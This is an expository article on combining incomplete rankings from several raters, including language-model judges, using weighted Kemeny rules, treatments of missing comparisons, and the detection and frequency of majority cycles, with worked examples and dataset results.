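# Combining incomplete rankings from several raters with weighted Kemeny rules

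## Ballots, pairwise counts and the Kemeny rule

Rank aggregation combines several raters' comparisons of the same alternatives into one collective result, usually a ranking from best to worst. The raters may be voters, students who grade one another's work, or language models that judge other models' answers. Most of the theory comes from the study of voting, and most of it assumes that every rater ranks all the alternatives. In practice, many raters rank only some of them, because they tire of a long list, skip items they know nothing about, or have seen only two.

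In a small example, a language model writes four responses, a, b, c and d, to one prompt, and five raters compare them. Rater 1 ranks all four in the order a, b, c, d, and rater 2 ranks them in the order b, c, d, a. Rater 3 reports only a preference for c over a. Raters 4 and 5 compare only a and b, and both prefer a. The problem is to combine these ballots into one ranking of the four responses.

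The question is hard partly because the majorities among these raters contradict one another, so no ranking can agree with all of them. It is also unclear whether rater 1, who reported six comparisons, should have six times the influence of rater 4, who reported one.

Groups this small are normal in work on language models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human judgments about model responses, required three to five independent annotators per sample. Each sample has two responses, so there is only one pair to put in order. Majorities can contradict one another only when there are three or more responses.

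Incomplete rankings can also change the outcome. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), a paper on language models that evaluate each other, gives an example with six models in which one evaluator's ranking has gaps. A method that needs complete rankings discards this one, but a pairwise method can keep it. The incomplete ranking adds one more comparison in favor of model A over model B, which changes the majority between the two models and therefore the final ranking.

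### Ballots as sets of pairs

Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019), in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, treat a rater's report, or ballot, as a set of ordered pairs, each of the form "this over that". The size of a ballot is the number of pairs it contains. Rater 3's ballot has size 1 because it contains only c over a. Rater 1's ballot has size 6 because it puts a over each of the other three responses, b over both c and d, and c over d. In general, a complete ranking of m alternatives contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

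The only condition on a ballot is that it contains no cycle. A rater may not report both a over b and b over a, or report a over b, b over c and c over a. A ballot need not cover every pair or even be transitive, so a rater who reports a over b and b over c may leave a and c uncompared.

Terzopoulou and Endriss give a plausible example of that last freedom, odd as it looks. Someone prefers the *New York Times* app to Facebook for news, and Facebook to Gmail for keeping in touch with friends, but can't rank the *Times* app against Gmail because they serve such different purposes. This ballot has size 2. Ranking the *Times* app above Gmail would make it size 3, and the difference can matter under a rule that takes ballot size into account. Endriss (2019), in *Voting with Incomplete Preferences*, a talk on the same work, adds more ordinary reasons for gaps. Voters may care about only some of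 the comparisons, be able to judge only some, or be asked about only some.

### Counts, margins and cycles

The pairwise count for a over b is the number of raters whose ballots contain that pair. Subtracting the count for b over a gives the margin of a over b. (Later, when some comparisons weigh more than others, the margin is the difference between the two total weights.) The five ballots yield these counts:

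| Pair | Raters for | Raters against | Count | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1, 4, 5 | 2 | 3 to 1 | 2 |
| b over c | 1, 2 | none | 2 to 0 | 2 |
| c over a | 2, 3 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 |
| b over d | 1, 2 | none | 2 to 0 | 2 |
| c over d | 1, 2 | none | 2 to 0 | 2 |
| a over d | 1 | 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

The counts add up to 15, which is also the sum of the five ballot sizes.

"Majority" here means a majority of the raters who compared the two alternatives. Only two of the five raters compared b with c, but both ranked b higher, so b beats c. Under this definition, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, which is a majority cycle. Any ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities, because whichever of the three it places highest, a majority prefers one of the other two.

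Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. This is often called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in a 1785 essay on majority decisions. The smallest example with complete rankings has three raters, whose rankings are a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats each of the others in a pairwise majority vote. When there is one, it is an obvious candidate for first place. The running example has none, because a loses to c, b loses to a, c loses to b, and d loses to both b and c.

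### The Kemeny rule

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that lies closest to the raters' own rankings. Closeness is usually measured by the swap distance, also known as the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Raters 1 and 2 disagree about a and b, a and c, and a and d, and agree about every other pair, so the distance between their rankings is 3. This is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbors that turns one ranking into the other, since a has to move down past b, then c, then d.

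The Kemeny rule returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to the raters' rankings. A similar rule may be much older than Kemeny. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking when voters sometimes make mistakes, and this amounts to the Kemeny rule.

The Kemeny rule returns the ranking that agrees with the largest number of the raters' pairwise comparisons. This description applies to a ballot with one pair as well as to a ballot with six, whereas the equivalent description in terms of distances between rankings seems to need complete ballots. The two are equivalent because any complete ranking contains either a pair that a rater reported or its reverse. Each rater's agreements and disagreements with the ranking therefore add up to the ballot size, which is fixed in advance, so minimizing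 disagreements is the same as maximizing agreements.

Several rankings can tie for best. For the three raters who rank a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, each of these rankings agrees with 5 of the 9 comparisons, and every other ranking agrees with fewer. Terzopoulou and Endriss keep all the tied rankings as the result. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) uses a fixed outside order of the alternatives to break ties, so the result is always a single ranking. The choice makes no difference for the five raters above, because their ballots have a single best ranking.

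### Weights that depend on ballot size

So far every comparison has counted as one. Terzopoulou and Endriss generalize this by letting a comparison's weight depend on the size of the ballot it comes from, and on nothing else. Write Bᵢ for the ballot of rater i, |Bᵢ| for its size, and w for a function that assigns a positive number to every possible size. A proposed ranking R, treated as a set of pairs like any ballot, then gets the score

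score(R) = Σᵢ w(|Bᵢ|) × |Bᵢ ∩ R|

where |Bᵢ ∩ R| is the number of pairs that ballot i and the ranking share. For each rater, one counts the shared pairs and multiplies by the weight that goes with that rater's ballot size. Then one adds up the results over all raters. The rule returns the ranking with the highest score. Any rule of this form is a weight rule.

The function w can take many shapes, though multiplying all its values by the same positive number changes nothing, since every ranking's score grows in the same proportion. Two choices matter most:

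- The constant-weight rule sets w = 1 for every ballot size. Each comparison counts the same, so a rater's total weight equals the number of comparisons reported.
- The equal-and-even-weight rule sets w = 1/size. Each rater has a total weight of 1, spread evenly over the pairs reported.

Peer grading, which Terzopoulou and Endriss use as a motivating case, clearly shows how much these rules differ. If one grader ranks three of twenty submissions and another ranks all twenty, the first ballot contains 3 pairs and the second contains 190. Under the constant-weight rule, the second grader has more than sixty times the total weight of the first. Under the equal-and-even-weight rule, the two graders have the same total weight, so each comparison by the first counts for more than sixty times as much as one by the second. Neither rule is obviously fair. A grader who read three submissions closely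 may know more about those three than someone who rushed through twenty, but the grader who ranked all twenty has done much more of the work, and it would be strange if that gave them no extra influence.

A steeper weighting could make w fall by a huge factor with each additional pair. A smaller ballot would then outweigh any realistic number of larger ones, and larger ballots would matter only where the smaller ones leave the result undecided. The weight could also rise with ballot size, but Endriss questions the appeal of this because it would give raters a reason to make up comparisons. A rater who added an invented opinion about c and d would strengthen their honest opinion about a and b.

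The choice of w matters only when some raters report more pairs than others. With four alternatives, every complete ranking contains six pairs, so if all raters submit complete rankings, they all get the same weight, w(6). A ranking's score is then w(6) times its total number of agreements, and since w(6) is positive, the ranking with the most agreements has the highest score. The same holds for any number of alternatives. As Terzopoulou and Endriss note, every weight rule that outputs a ranking is therefore the Kemeny rule when the rankings are complete. This is probably why there is little about such weights in classical voting theory.

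### The five raters under constant weights

With w = 1, the score of a ranking is the number of reported comparisons it agrees with. The ranking a, b, c, d agrees with all 6 pairs from rater 1 and with 3 from rater 2 (b over c, b over d and c over d). It agrees with none from rater 3, who reported only c over a, and with one each from raters 4 and 5. Its score is 11 out of 15.

No other ranking reaches 11, which can be shown without scoring all 24. A ranking that matched the larger count on every pair would agree with 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 12 comparisons (the final 1 comes from a and d, where the raters are tied and either order agrees with one of them). Each time a ranking goes against a majority, its total falls by that majority's margin. For instance, putting b above a agrees with one rater instead of three, so the total falls by 2.

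Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proves the same identity in terms of disagreements. A ranking's total disagreement equals the sum of the smaller counts over all pairs, which is the same for every ranking, plus the margins of the majorities it overturns. In the example, the smaller counts sum to 3. The proof is for complete rankings, but it carries over to incomplete ballots because it treats each pair separately and uses only that pair's two counts.

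The problem is now one of giving up as little margin as possible. Peters (2016), in *Kemeny is NP-hard for 7 Voters*, describes this as a task on a diagram. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair, label it with the margin, and turn around arrows of the smallest possible total weight so that no cycle is left. In the example the only cycle runs through a, b and c, and breaking it means turning around at least one of its three arrows:

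| Majority overruled | Margin lost | Best rankings that result | Comparisons agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| c over a | 1 | a, b, c, d | 11 |
| b over c | 2 | c, a, b, d | 10 |
| a over b | 2 | b, c, a, d and b, c, d, a | 10 |

The narrowest majority in the cycle is c over a, at 2 to 1, and the ranking a, b, c, d gives up only that one. It keeps every other majority, and those majorities leave no freedom in the order: a must come before b, b before c, and c before d. So the best ranking is unique. (With four alternatives the search is trivial. In general the computation is hard, and Madarasi proves that it is NP-complete even for three complete rankings.)

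The ranking wins by only one comparison out of 15. It also depends heavily on raters 1 and 2, who supply 12 of those comparisons. All the support for b over c comes from their two ballots, while rater 3's entire ballot is the one comparison, c over a, that the ranking contradicts. Weighting by 1/size gives more influence to the three raters who each reported a single pair, and it produces a different ranking from the same five ballots.

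## Deciding what a missing comparison means

The pairwise counts for the five raters depend on how missing comparisons are interpreted. Raters 4 and 5 put a over b and didn't rank c or d, so the counts include only their preference for a over b. That is right if nobody showed them c and d. But if they saw all four responses and listed their two favorites, they also prefer both a and b to c and d, and the counts omit four of each rater's five preferences.

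Suppose all three short ballots are lists of favorites. Rater 3 then has c first and a second, with b and d tied below, while raters 4 and 5 have a first and b second, with c and d tied below. The 2 to 1 majority for c over a becomes 3 to 2 for a over c, so the cycle disappears and a beats every other response. But a now beats d by 4 to 1, even though only raters 1 and 2 ranked both, and they disagreed. If the other three raters never saw d, that margin is an artifact of treating their ballots as lists of favorites.

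### Five readings of a gap

| What the gap means | Typical case | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The rater was never asked | Each student grades a handful of exams | Count nothing |
| The rater has a view that nobody has collected yet | A poll is still open | Consider all completions |
| The rater cannot compare the two | Each is better in a different respect | Count nothing |
| The rater holds them equal | Two answers differ only in wording | Record a tie |
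| Unranked items are worse | The rater lists a top three | Place them last |

Peer grading and crowdsourcing produce gaps of the "never asked" kind. Caragiannis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2016) point out in *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation* that graders could in principle judge other exams but aren't asked to. A missing judgment therefore doesn't reflect a grader's opinion of the exam, and placing that exam last would penalize its author for how the organizers assigned the grading.

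Terzopoulou's dissertation, *Collective Decisions with Incomplete Individual Opinions* (2021), uses the choice of its own defense date as an example of two options that a person cannot compare. A date in early June would allow a long summer break and one in late June a more comfortable spring of writing, and Terzopoulou could not rank June 5 against June 25. It is sensible to count nothing for this pair too. Unlike with the peer graders, asking again may not help, and an answer given under pressure might be little better than a coin toss.

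A missing comparison is different from a tie. Terzopoulou calls a rater indifferent when the options are equally good on every criterion, and calls the options incomparable when each is better on some criterion. Ties must also be transitive, while incomparability need not be. Rater 4 prefers a to b but compares c with neither. These two gaps cannot both be ties, because a and b would then be tied as well.

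A top-three list is easy to confuse with a list of the items a rater happens to know. Lang's survey *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* distinguishes truncated ballots, where every unlisted item ranks below every listed one, from incomplete lists, where, for example, voters rank only the films they have seen and an unseen film could belong anywhere. The two can look identical in a file of rankings, so someone has to record what the raters saw and what instructions they were given.

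### Considering every completion

When raters have complete rankings in mind but only part of them is known, we can ask what the missing parts could change. Konczak and Lang, in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, call this epistemic incompleteness and distinguish it from intrinsic incompleteness, where the voter refuses to compare. They list three ways to extend a voting rule to incomplete ballots: apply it to every completion and gather the results, choose one or a few completions, or rewrite the rule so that it accepts gaps directly. Terzopoulou and Endriss take the third approach with their weight rules. For benchmarks where some language systems have no score for some tasks, *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) fills in the partial rankings by a combinatorial method and then applies a standard rule.

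Konczak and Lang consider every completion of the ballots, where a completion replaces each ballot with a full ranking that keeps the order of every reported pair. An alternative is a possible winner if it wins in at least one completion, and a necessary winner if it wins in all of them. No more data is needed to establish that a necessary winner wins. Alternatives that are not possible winners can be dropped from further questioning.

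Lang gives a small example with three voters. Voter 1 says only that a is best, voter 2 says only that b is better than a, and voter 3 ranks c, a, b. These ballots have six completions. In some of them a is the Condorcet winner, in others c is, and in the rest there is none. Since a already beats b by 2 to 1, whether a is the Condorcet winner depends only on how voter 2 ranks a against c. If voter 2 prefers a to c, then a is a necessary Condorcet winner, although voter 1's order of b and c is still unknown. The approach probably appeals to someone paying for comparisons mainly because it shows which question is worth asking next.

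It is much less informative when the gaps are larger. In the running example, b cannot become a Condorcet winner, because three of the five raters already prefer a to b. The other three responses still can. Even d would become one if raters 3, 4 and 5 all put it first, although both complete ballots place it below b and c. Lang observes that with incomplete lists almost every candidate is typically a possible winner.

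Researchers have proposed several ways to extract more information from the completions. One is to count the share in which each alternative wins. The exact share is hard to compute, but for some rules a random sample of completions gives a good estimate. Another is to choose the alternative that comes closest to the best one in its worst case, though Lang notes that this alternative need not even be a possible winner. In *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences*, Imber and Kimelfeld (2020) study how to compute the best and worst rank an alternative can reach, which is useful for making a shortlist.

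The number of completions grows exponentially, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. A shortcut for testing whether x can be a Condorcet winner is to place x as high as its reported comparisons allow on every ballot, then check whether a majority ranks it above each rival. Konczak and Lang proposed a similar shortcut for the Borda rule, which gives an alternative one point for each alternative ranked below it. They compared the highest score x could get with the lowest score of each rival, and declared x a possible winner if no rival's lowest score was higher.

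That test is wrong, as their own worked example shows when taken with three voters. The first voter puts w first and z last and leaves x and y uncompared. The other two rank y above x and x above w, and say nothing about z. The highest possible score for x is 6 and the lowest for y is 5, so x passes. But y gets at least one point more than x from each of the last two voters, and x can win back only one from the first, so x never wins. The test fails because it compares x's highest score with y's lowest, although the two come from different completions and can't occur together. Terzopoulou and Endriss cite a later proof by Xia and Conitzer that finding possible winners under the Borda rule is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case.

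### Adding implied pairs

Someone who prefers c to a and a to b probably prefers c to b as well. Adding that pair to their ballot can change the result. Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example with three ballots. The first contains a over b, b over c and a over c. The other two each contain only a over b and c over a.

There are seven reported comparisons. The ranking a, b, c agrees with all three on the first ballot and with one on each of the others, so its score is 5. The ranking c, a, b agrees with one on the first ballot and with both on each of the others, which also makes 5. Now suppose the raters have complete rankings in mind. The second and third ballots then have only one possible completion, c, a, b, which adds c over b to each:

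| Ranking | Reported pairs only | With the implied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 5 of 7 | 5 of 9 |
| c, a, b | 5 of 7 | 7 of 9 |
| a, c, b | 4 of 7 | 6 of 9 |
| any other | at most 3 of 7 | at most 4 of 9 |

The tie is broken, and the ranking c, a, b wins. Previously, only one rater had compared b and c, and that rater preferred b. Now c has a 2 to 1 majority over b.

Adding a pair also increases the ballot size, which affects any rule that sets weights by size. Suppose one rater reports a over b and b over c, and another reports b over a and d over e. With a weight of 1/size, each comparison counts for one half, and a and b tie. Adding the implied a over c to the first ballot reduces the weight of each comparison on that ballot to one third, so b moves ahead of a, even though the new pair favors a and neither rater disputes it.

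This decision has to come before the choice of weights. If the raters have full rankings in mind, leaving out the implied pairs discards information and makes the result depend on the interface. A rater who drags three items into the order c, a, b has reported three pairs, while one who expresses the same ranking by answering two questions has reported two. But for the person who could not rank the *New York Times* app against Gmail, adding the implied pair would record a preference they don't have.

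### Distances between incomplete rankings

Another line of work measures the distance between two rankings when each may omit some items. The simplest measure, the projected Kemeny–Snell distance, is the swap distance over only the items that both rankings contain. It makes no assumptions about unranked items. However, Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield (2018) object in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* that it favors judges who rank many items, because longer rankings contain more pairs on which judges can disagree.

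Moreno-Centeno and Escobedo (2016), in *Axiomatic aggregation of incomplete rankings*, set out axioms for such a distance and proved that exactly one distance satisfies them. Among the axioms are these:

- Only items that both rankings contain may affect the distance.
- The distance is the same in both directions and does not depend on the items' names.
- It runs from 0, when the rankings agree on all the items they share, to 1, when one is the exact reverse of the other on those items.
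- A relaxed triangle inequality holds, restricted to items that all three rankings contain.

Under the ordinary triangle inequality, the distance between two rankings is at most the sum of their distances to any third ranking. The inequality has to be relaxed here because a ranking that shares no items with two others is at distance 0 from both, even if those two are exact opposites.

The requirement that the distance run from 0 to 1 leads to a normalization. If two rankings have k items in common, with k at least 2, their distance is

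d = (number of reversed pairs) / (k(k − 1)/2)

and a pair that one ranking ties and the other does not counts as half a reversal. With fewer than two common items, d = 0. In the running example, a, b, c, d reverses three of rater 2's six pairs and the only pair from rater 3. The projected distances are 3 and 1, the normalized ones 1/2 and 1. Before normalization rater 2 looks like the more aggrieved of the two, and afterwards rater 3 does.

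This is the same as the choice between weight functions, at least when the raters submit rankings without ties. The collective ranking contains every item, so the items it shares with a rater's ranking are the ones that rater ranked, and k(k − 1)/2 is the ballot size. Minimizing the total projected distance therefore gives the constant-weight rule, and minimizing the total normalized distance gives the equal-and-even-weight rule. The axioms don't determine which rule is fairer, since the 0-to-1 requirement practically amounts to assuming that each rater should have the same maximum influence. These distances also don't cover a ballot like the one about the apps, which cannot be written as a list of positions.

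### Correlations and ties

Escobedo and colleagues reach the same result from correlation. For every ordered pair of items, a ranking gets the entry 1 if it places the first item above the second or ties them, −1 if it places the first below the second, and 0 if it leaves out either item. The correlation coefficient of two rankings is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by k(k − 1). On the shared items, it is 1 for full agreement and −1 for exact reversal. The coefficient equals 1 − 2d, so maximizing total correlation gives the same consensus as minimizing total normalized distance.

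An older version of the coefficient divides by n(n − 1), where n is the number of all items, ranked or not. A ranking that contains only two of three items then has a correlation of 1/3 with itself. Escobedo and colleagues give an example of the problem with ten judges and five items. Three judges prefer item 1 to item 2, and two judges each prefer 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 5. These nine judges rank no other items. The tenth judge ranks all five items as tied. One would expect the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but the old coefficient gives the all-tied ranking the higher score. Before dividing by 20, the all-tied ranking gets 20 points, all from the tenth judge, while the expected order gets 18, 2 from each of the other nine. With the new denominator, the all-tied ranking totals 1 and the expected order totals 9.

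In this framework, the tenth judge in the example has judged all ten pairs by declaring them tied. In Terzopoulou and Endriss's model, ballots contain only strict preferences, so the same judge would submit an empty ballot and have no influence.

The penalty for breaking a tie is a choice. Akbari and Escobedo (2023), in *Beyond kemeny rank aggregation*, study a distance for complete rankings in which a full reversal adds 1 and a pair tied in only one of the two rankings adds p, a number between 0 and 1. Setting p = 1/2 gives the usual half reversal. Suppose ten raters split 6 to 4 on a pair. Following the majority adds 4 to the total distance and declaring a tie adds 10p, so on that pair alone a tie gives a smaller total whenever p is below 0.4. At p = 0, a ranking that ties everything is at distance zero from every rater's ranking. It is therefore always optimal, which is a useless result.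 The distance is a metric only when p is at least 1/2.

### One framework for several readings

Andrieu, Cohen-Boulakia and colleagues (2023), in *A unifying rank aggregation framework to suitably and efficiently aggregate any kind of rankings*, argue that no single treatment of missing comparisons suits every use, and they put many of the treatments into one family of Kemeny scores. The user sets penalties that depend on how both the rater and the consensus rank a pair. The rater may have put the first item ahead, put the second ahead, tied them, ranked only the first, ranked only the second, or ranked neither. One list of six penalties covers these cases when the consensus orders the pair, and a separate list applies when the consensus ties it.

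The documentation of a Python package built on the framework, corankco's *scoring scheme*, includes three presets that differ only in what they do with unranked items:

| Choice made by the consensus | Induced measure | Unifying | Pseudo-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts an unranked item above a ranked one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ties an unranked item with a ranked one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Puts two unranked items in some order | 0 | 1 | 0 |
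| Ties two unranked items | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The induced measure adds no penalty for a missing comparison, so it suits raters who were never asked to make it. The unifying preset treats unranked items as tied for last place. The pseudo-distance also places them below the ranked items but leaves their order among themselves unspecified. This seems more believable for a top-three list, since a rater who stops after three hasn't said that the rest are equal. All three presets add a penalty of 1 for reversing a reported preference or breaking a reported tie, and none normalizes by ballot size.

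### When gaps are not random

Ignoring a missing comparison works well when the reason it is missing is unrelated to the rater's opinion, for example when the organizers randomly choose which pairs each rater sees. But raters often choose what they rate. Guests rank the hotels they stayed in, which they presumably picked because they expected to like them.

Raters who skip hard pairs cause a less visible problem. For example, 60 of 100 raters might slightly prefer a to b, while 40 clearly prefer b. If half of the 60 skip the pair because it is too close and all of the 40 answer, b wins the count 40 to 30, although a majority prefers a. Recording the skips as ties wouldn't fix this, since a tie favors neither side. If the same share of each group skipped the pair, a would still win, but by a smaller margin.

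Skipping also affects how much the remaining comparisons can be trusted. A rater who answers only when sure may well be more accurate on those answers than one who answers everything, and Terzopoulou notes that the reason a comparison is missing may be related to the rater's accuracy. Raters may also leave out true preferences on purpose to get a result they prefer, which Kruger and Terzopoulou study.

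A form that offers "too close to call", "don't know these" and "can't be compared" as separate answers would remove much of the guesswork, and these options are easy to add. For existing data, checking the possible completions shows whether the majority depends on the missing answers, regardless of why raters skipped. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a and 40 prefer b, but 30 of the 60 skip the pair. The recorded count is then 40 to 30 for b, and the full count could be anything from 70 to 30 for b to 60 to 40 for a, so the majority is unknown. If only 9 of the 60 had skipped, a would lead by 51 to 40 and would keep its majority even if all 9 missing answers went to b.

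## Finding majority cycles and judging whether they are real

If nobody showed raters 3, 4 and 5 the responses missing from their ballots, the original counts still apply, and a, b and c form a majority cycle. One can spot this cycle by eye because there are only four responses, but twenty responses have 190 pairs, so finding cycles among them requires a systematic method.

### From counts to cycles

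1. Draw an arrow from one alternative to another wherever a strict majority favors the first. Draw nothing for a tie or for a pair that nobody compared.
2. Sort the alternatives into groups, putting two together if each can reach the other by following arrows.
3. For every group with more than one member, list the count and margin behind each arrow inside it.

In the running example, following the arrows from any of a, b and c leads to the other two. Arrows lead from b and c to d, but none leaves d. So a, b and c form one group, joined by arrows with margins of 2, 2 and 1, and d is on its own. Standard graph-search programs find the groups in time proportional to the total number of alternatives and arrows.

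The way a tie is handled can create a cycle. *Aligning with Logic* (2024), a paper on the consistency of language models' judgments, draws an arrow whenever the preference is at least one half, so a tie counts as a win for whichever item comes first in the list. In the running example, a and d are tied. An arrow from a to d would add no cycle, but one from d to a would close a second cycle, a → b → d → a, and add d to the group.

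*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking triangles, or cycles of three, is enough to tell whether any cycle exists, provided every pair has a strict majority. Any cycle of four or more then also has an arrow between its first and third alternatives. Whichever way that arrow points, it closes a shorter cycle, and repeating the step leads to a triangle.

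The shortcut fails when pairs are tied or missing. Suppose four raters rank a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; c, d, a, b; and d, a, b, c. Majorities of 3 to 1 put a over b, b over c, c over d and d over a, while a ties with c and b ties with d, so there is a cycle but no triangle. The same happens if the four raters each report only one preference, respectively a over b, b over c, c over d and d over a. Looking for groups is safer when ballots are incomplete.

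When every pair does have a winner, there is a quick way to count the triangles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula,

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

where n is the number of alternatives and sᵢ is the number that alternative i beats. The first term counts all triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one alternative beats the other two, and the second term counts those triples. Dividing T by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no triangles. For seven alternatives the largest value is 14, out of 35 triples.

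If some pairs are missing at random, the share of fully compared triples that form cycles is an unbiased estimate of the overall share. If raters instead skip close pairs, the estimate will probably be too low, because cycles are most likely where pairs are close.

### Disagreement and patchy coverage

Three raters who rank a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b split 2 to 1 on every pair, and their majorities form a cycle of a over b, b over c, and c over a. Three raters who each report a different one of those three preferences, and nothing else, produce the same cycle. In the second case, each majority is a single rater, and no two raters disagree because no two compared the same pair.

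The single-pair ballots might come from raters who hold the three rotating rankings, but they also fit many other rankings. Each ballot has three possible completions, which makes 27 combinations, and only 3 of these contain a majority cycle, so asking the same raters about the other pairs could easily remove the cycle. This can't happen when the raters have already ranked everything, because there are no pairs left to ask about.

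One can often tell the two cases apart by adding up the majority shares around a triangle. A complete ranking can agree with at most two of the three arrows, so if the same raters compared all three pairs, the shares add up to at most 2. They add up to exactly 2 for the rotating rankings and to 3 for the single-pair ballots. In the running example, the shares are 3/4, 1 and 2/3, or about 2.4 in total, so the same raters cannot have compared all three pairs. Raters 1 and 2, the only ones who compared all of a, b and c, split evenly on a against b and on a against c. Raters 4 and 5 break the first tie in favor of a, and rater 3 breaks the second in favor of c.

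A language model that judges one pair at a time can also produce a cycle by itself, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports such cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A ballot cannot contain a cycle, so the analyst has to repair or discard these judgments before counting majorities.

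### The chance of a cycle in theory

With n responses and at least three labelers, Liu, Long and colleagues prove that a majority cycle occurs with probability at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As the number of responses grows, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially. They present this as a limit on reward models, which cannot represent a cycle.

The theorem has two versions. In one, each labeler independently draws a complete ranking, with all rankings equally likely. The other uses the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A labeler picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the second from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between fixed bounds A and B, and the constants then depend on A, B and the number of labelers.

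A short calculation for three labelers and equally likely rankings shows where the exponential comes from. Any three given responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. If the n responses are split into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18) to the power n/3. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 43% for 30 responses and more than 99% for 300, but for four responses this lower bound is less than 6%. The true chances are higher because the calculation ignores all other triples.

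Real raters may behave quite differently. If all rankings are equally likely, raters prefer one response to another only by chance. The Luce model allows for better and worse responses, but each rater still puts the worst above the best with probability at least A/(A + B), however many responses there are. If some responses are excellent and others unusable, that probability should be close to zero, and the guaranteed rate of cycles becomes very small. The theorem also assumes that every rater ranks every response and draws from the same distribution, so it is of little use for judging cycles among five raters and four responses.

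For three responses, Liu, Long and colleagues simulated populations by drawing the shares of the six possible rankings at random. About 6% of these populations had a cycle, but this figure also depends on the assumption that all combinations of shares are equally likely.

### How often cycles occur in data

Human raters produce fewer cycles than random rankings do. For *TASTE* (2026), Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues had professional designers compare images from four text-to-image models. Five designers judged each prompt on one of nine criteria, such as typography or color harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. Majority cycles appeared on 84 of the 720 prompts, or 12%. The researchers also drew samples of the same size, five raters and four items, from three older datasets:

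| Source of the rankings | Samples with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21.1% |
| Film ratings (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| Designers, by criterion | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| Sushi preferences | 10.7% |
| Photo-style generated images (HPSv2) | 6.0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share one weak order, with individual noise, and are not split into factions. The low rates fit a shared order, although the rate was significantly below the random one for only four of the nine criteria. But low rates don't rule out factions. If three designers rank a, b, c, d and two rank d, c, b, a, the factions have opposite orders, but the majority follows the larger faction and there is no cycle. Factions cause cycles when their orders are rotations of each other, as in the three-rater example.

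Cycles are much rarer in large groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found them in 17% of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Cycles also don't always involve the top alternative. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports an example from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. No total ordering fit the human votes, but GPT-4 beat every other selected model, so someone who needed only a winner could have ignored the problem.

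*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) found a directed triangle in 1,249 of 3,600 profiles (35%) built from language-model judges' scores. Each profile contains one judge's scores for seven systems on five questions, with each question acting as a rater. The 3,600 profiles cover every combination of ten judges, nine sets of seven systems and 40 blocks of questions. The rate ranged from 22% to 41% across the nine sets.

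This design makes cycles likely. The researchers grouped systems of similar ability, and five questions often leave narrow margins. Seven systems form 35 triples, and a profile counts as cyclic if any one of them is cyclic. When the researchers replaced each table of results with the closest one that needs only two numbers per system, 103 of the 1,249 profiles remained cyclic. Such tables can contain cycles, so the drop suggests that most of the cyclic triples were accidents of small samples. The simplification could also erase a weak but genuine cycle, so the drop doesn't prove this.

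*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treated metrics as raters and found an even higher rate of cycles. It studied 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using results from the benchmark suite HELM. In formal logic, accuracy gives the order GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5; speed gives Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4; and brevity gives GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. A majority of these metrics therefore ranks GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, forming a cycle. A search over triples of accuracy and efficiency metrics found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

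That is the number of subjects on which a search can find a cycle, and the search had many combinations to try, since there are 1,771 ways to choose three models from 23 for each triple of metrics. The same study also looked for single-peaked rankings, where the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the farther they are from it on either side. Majorities cannot form a cycle when rankings are single-peaked. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or 41%.

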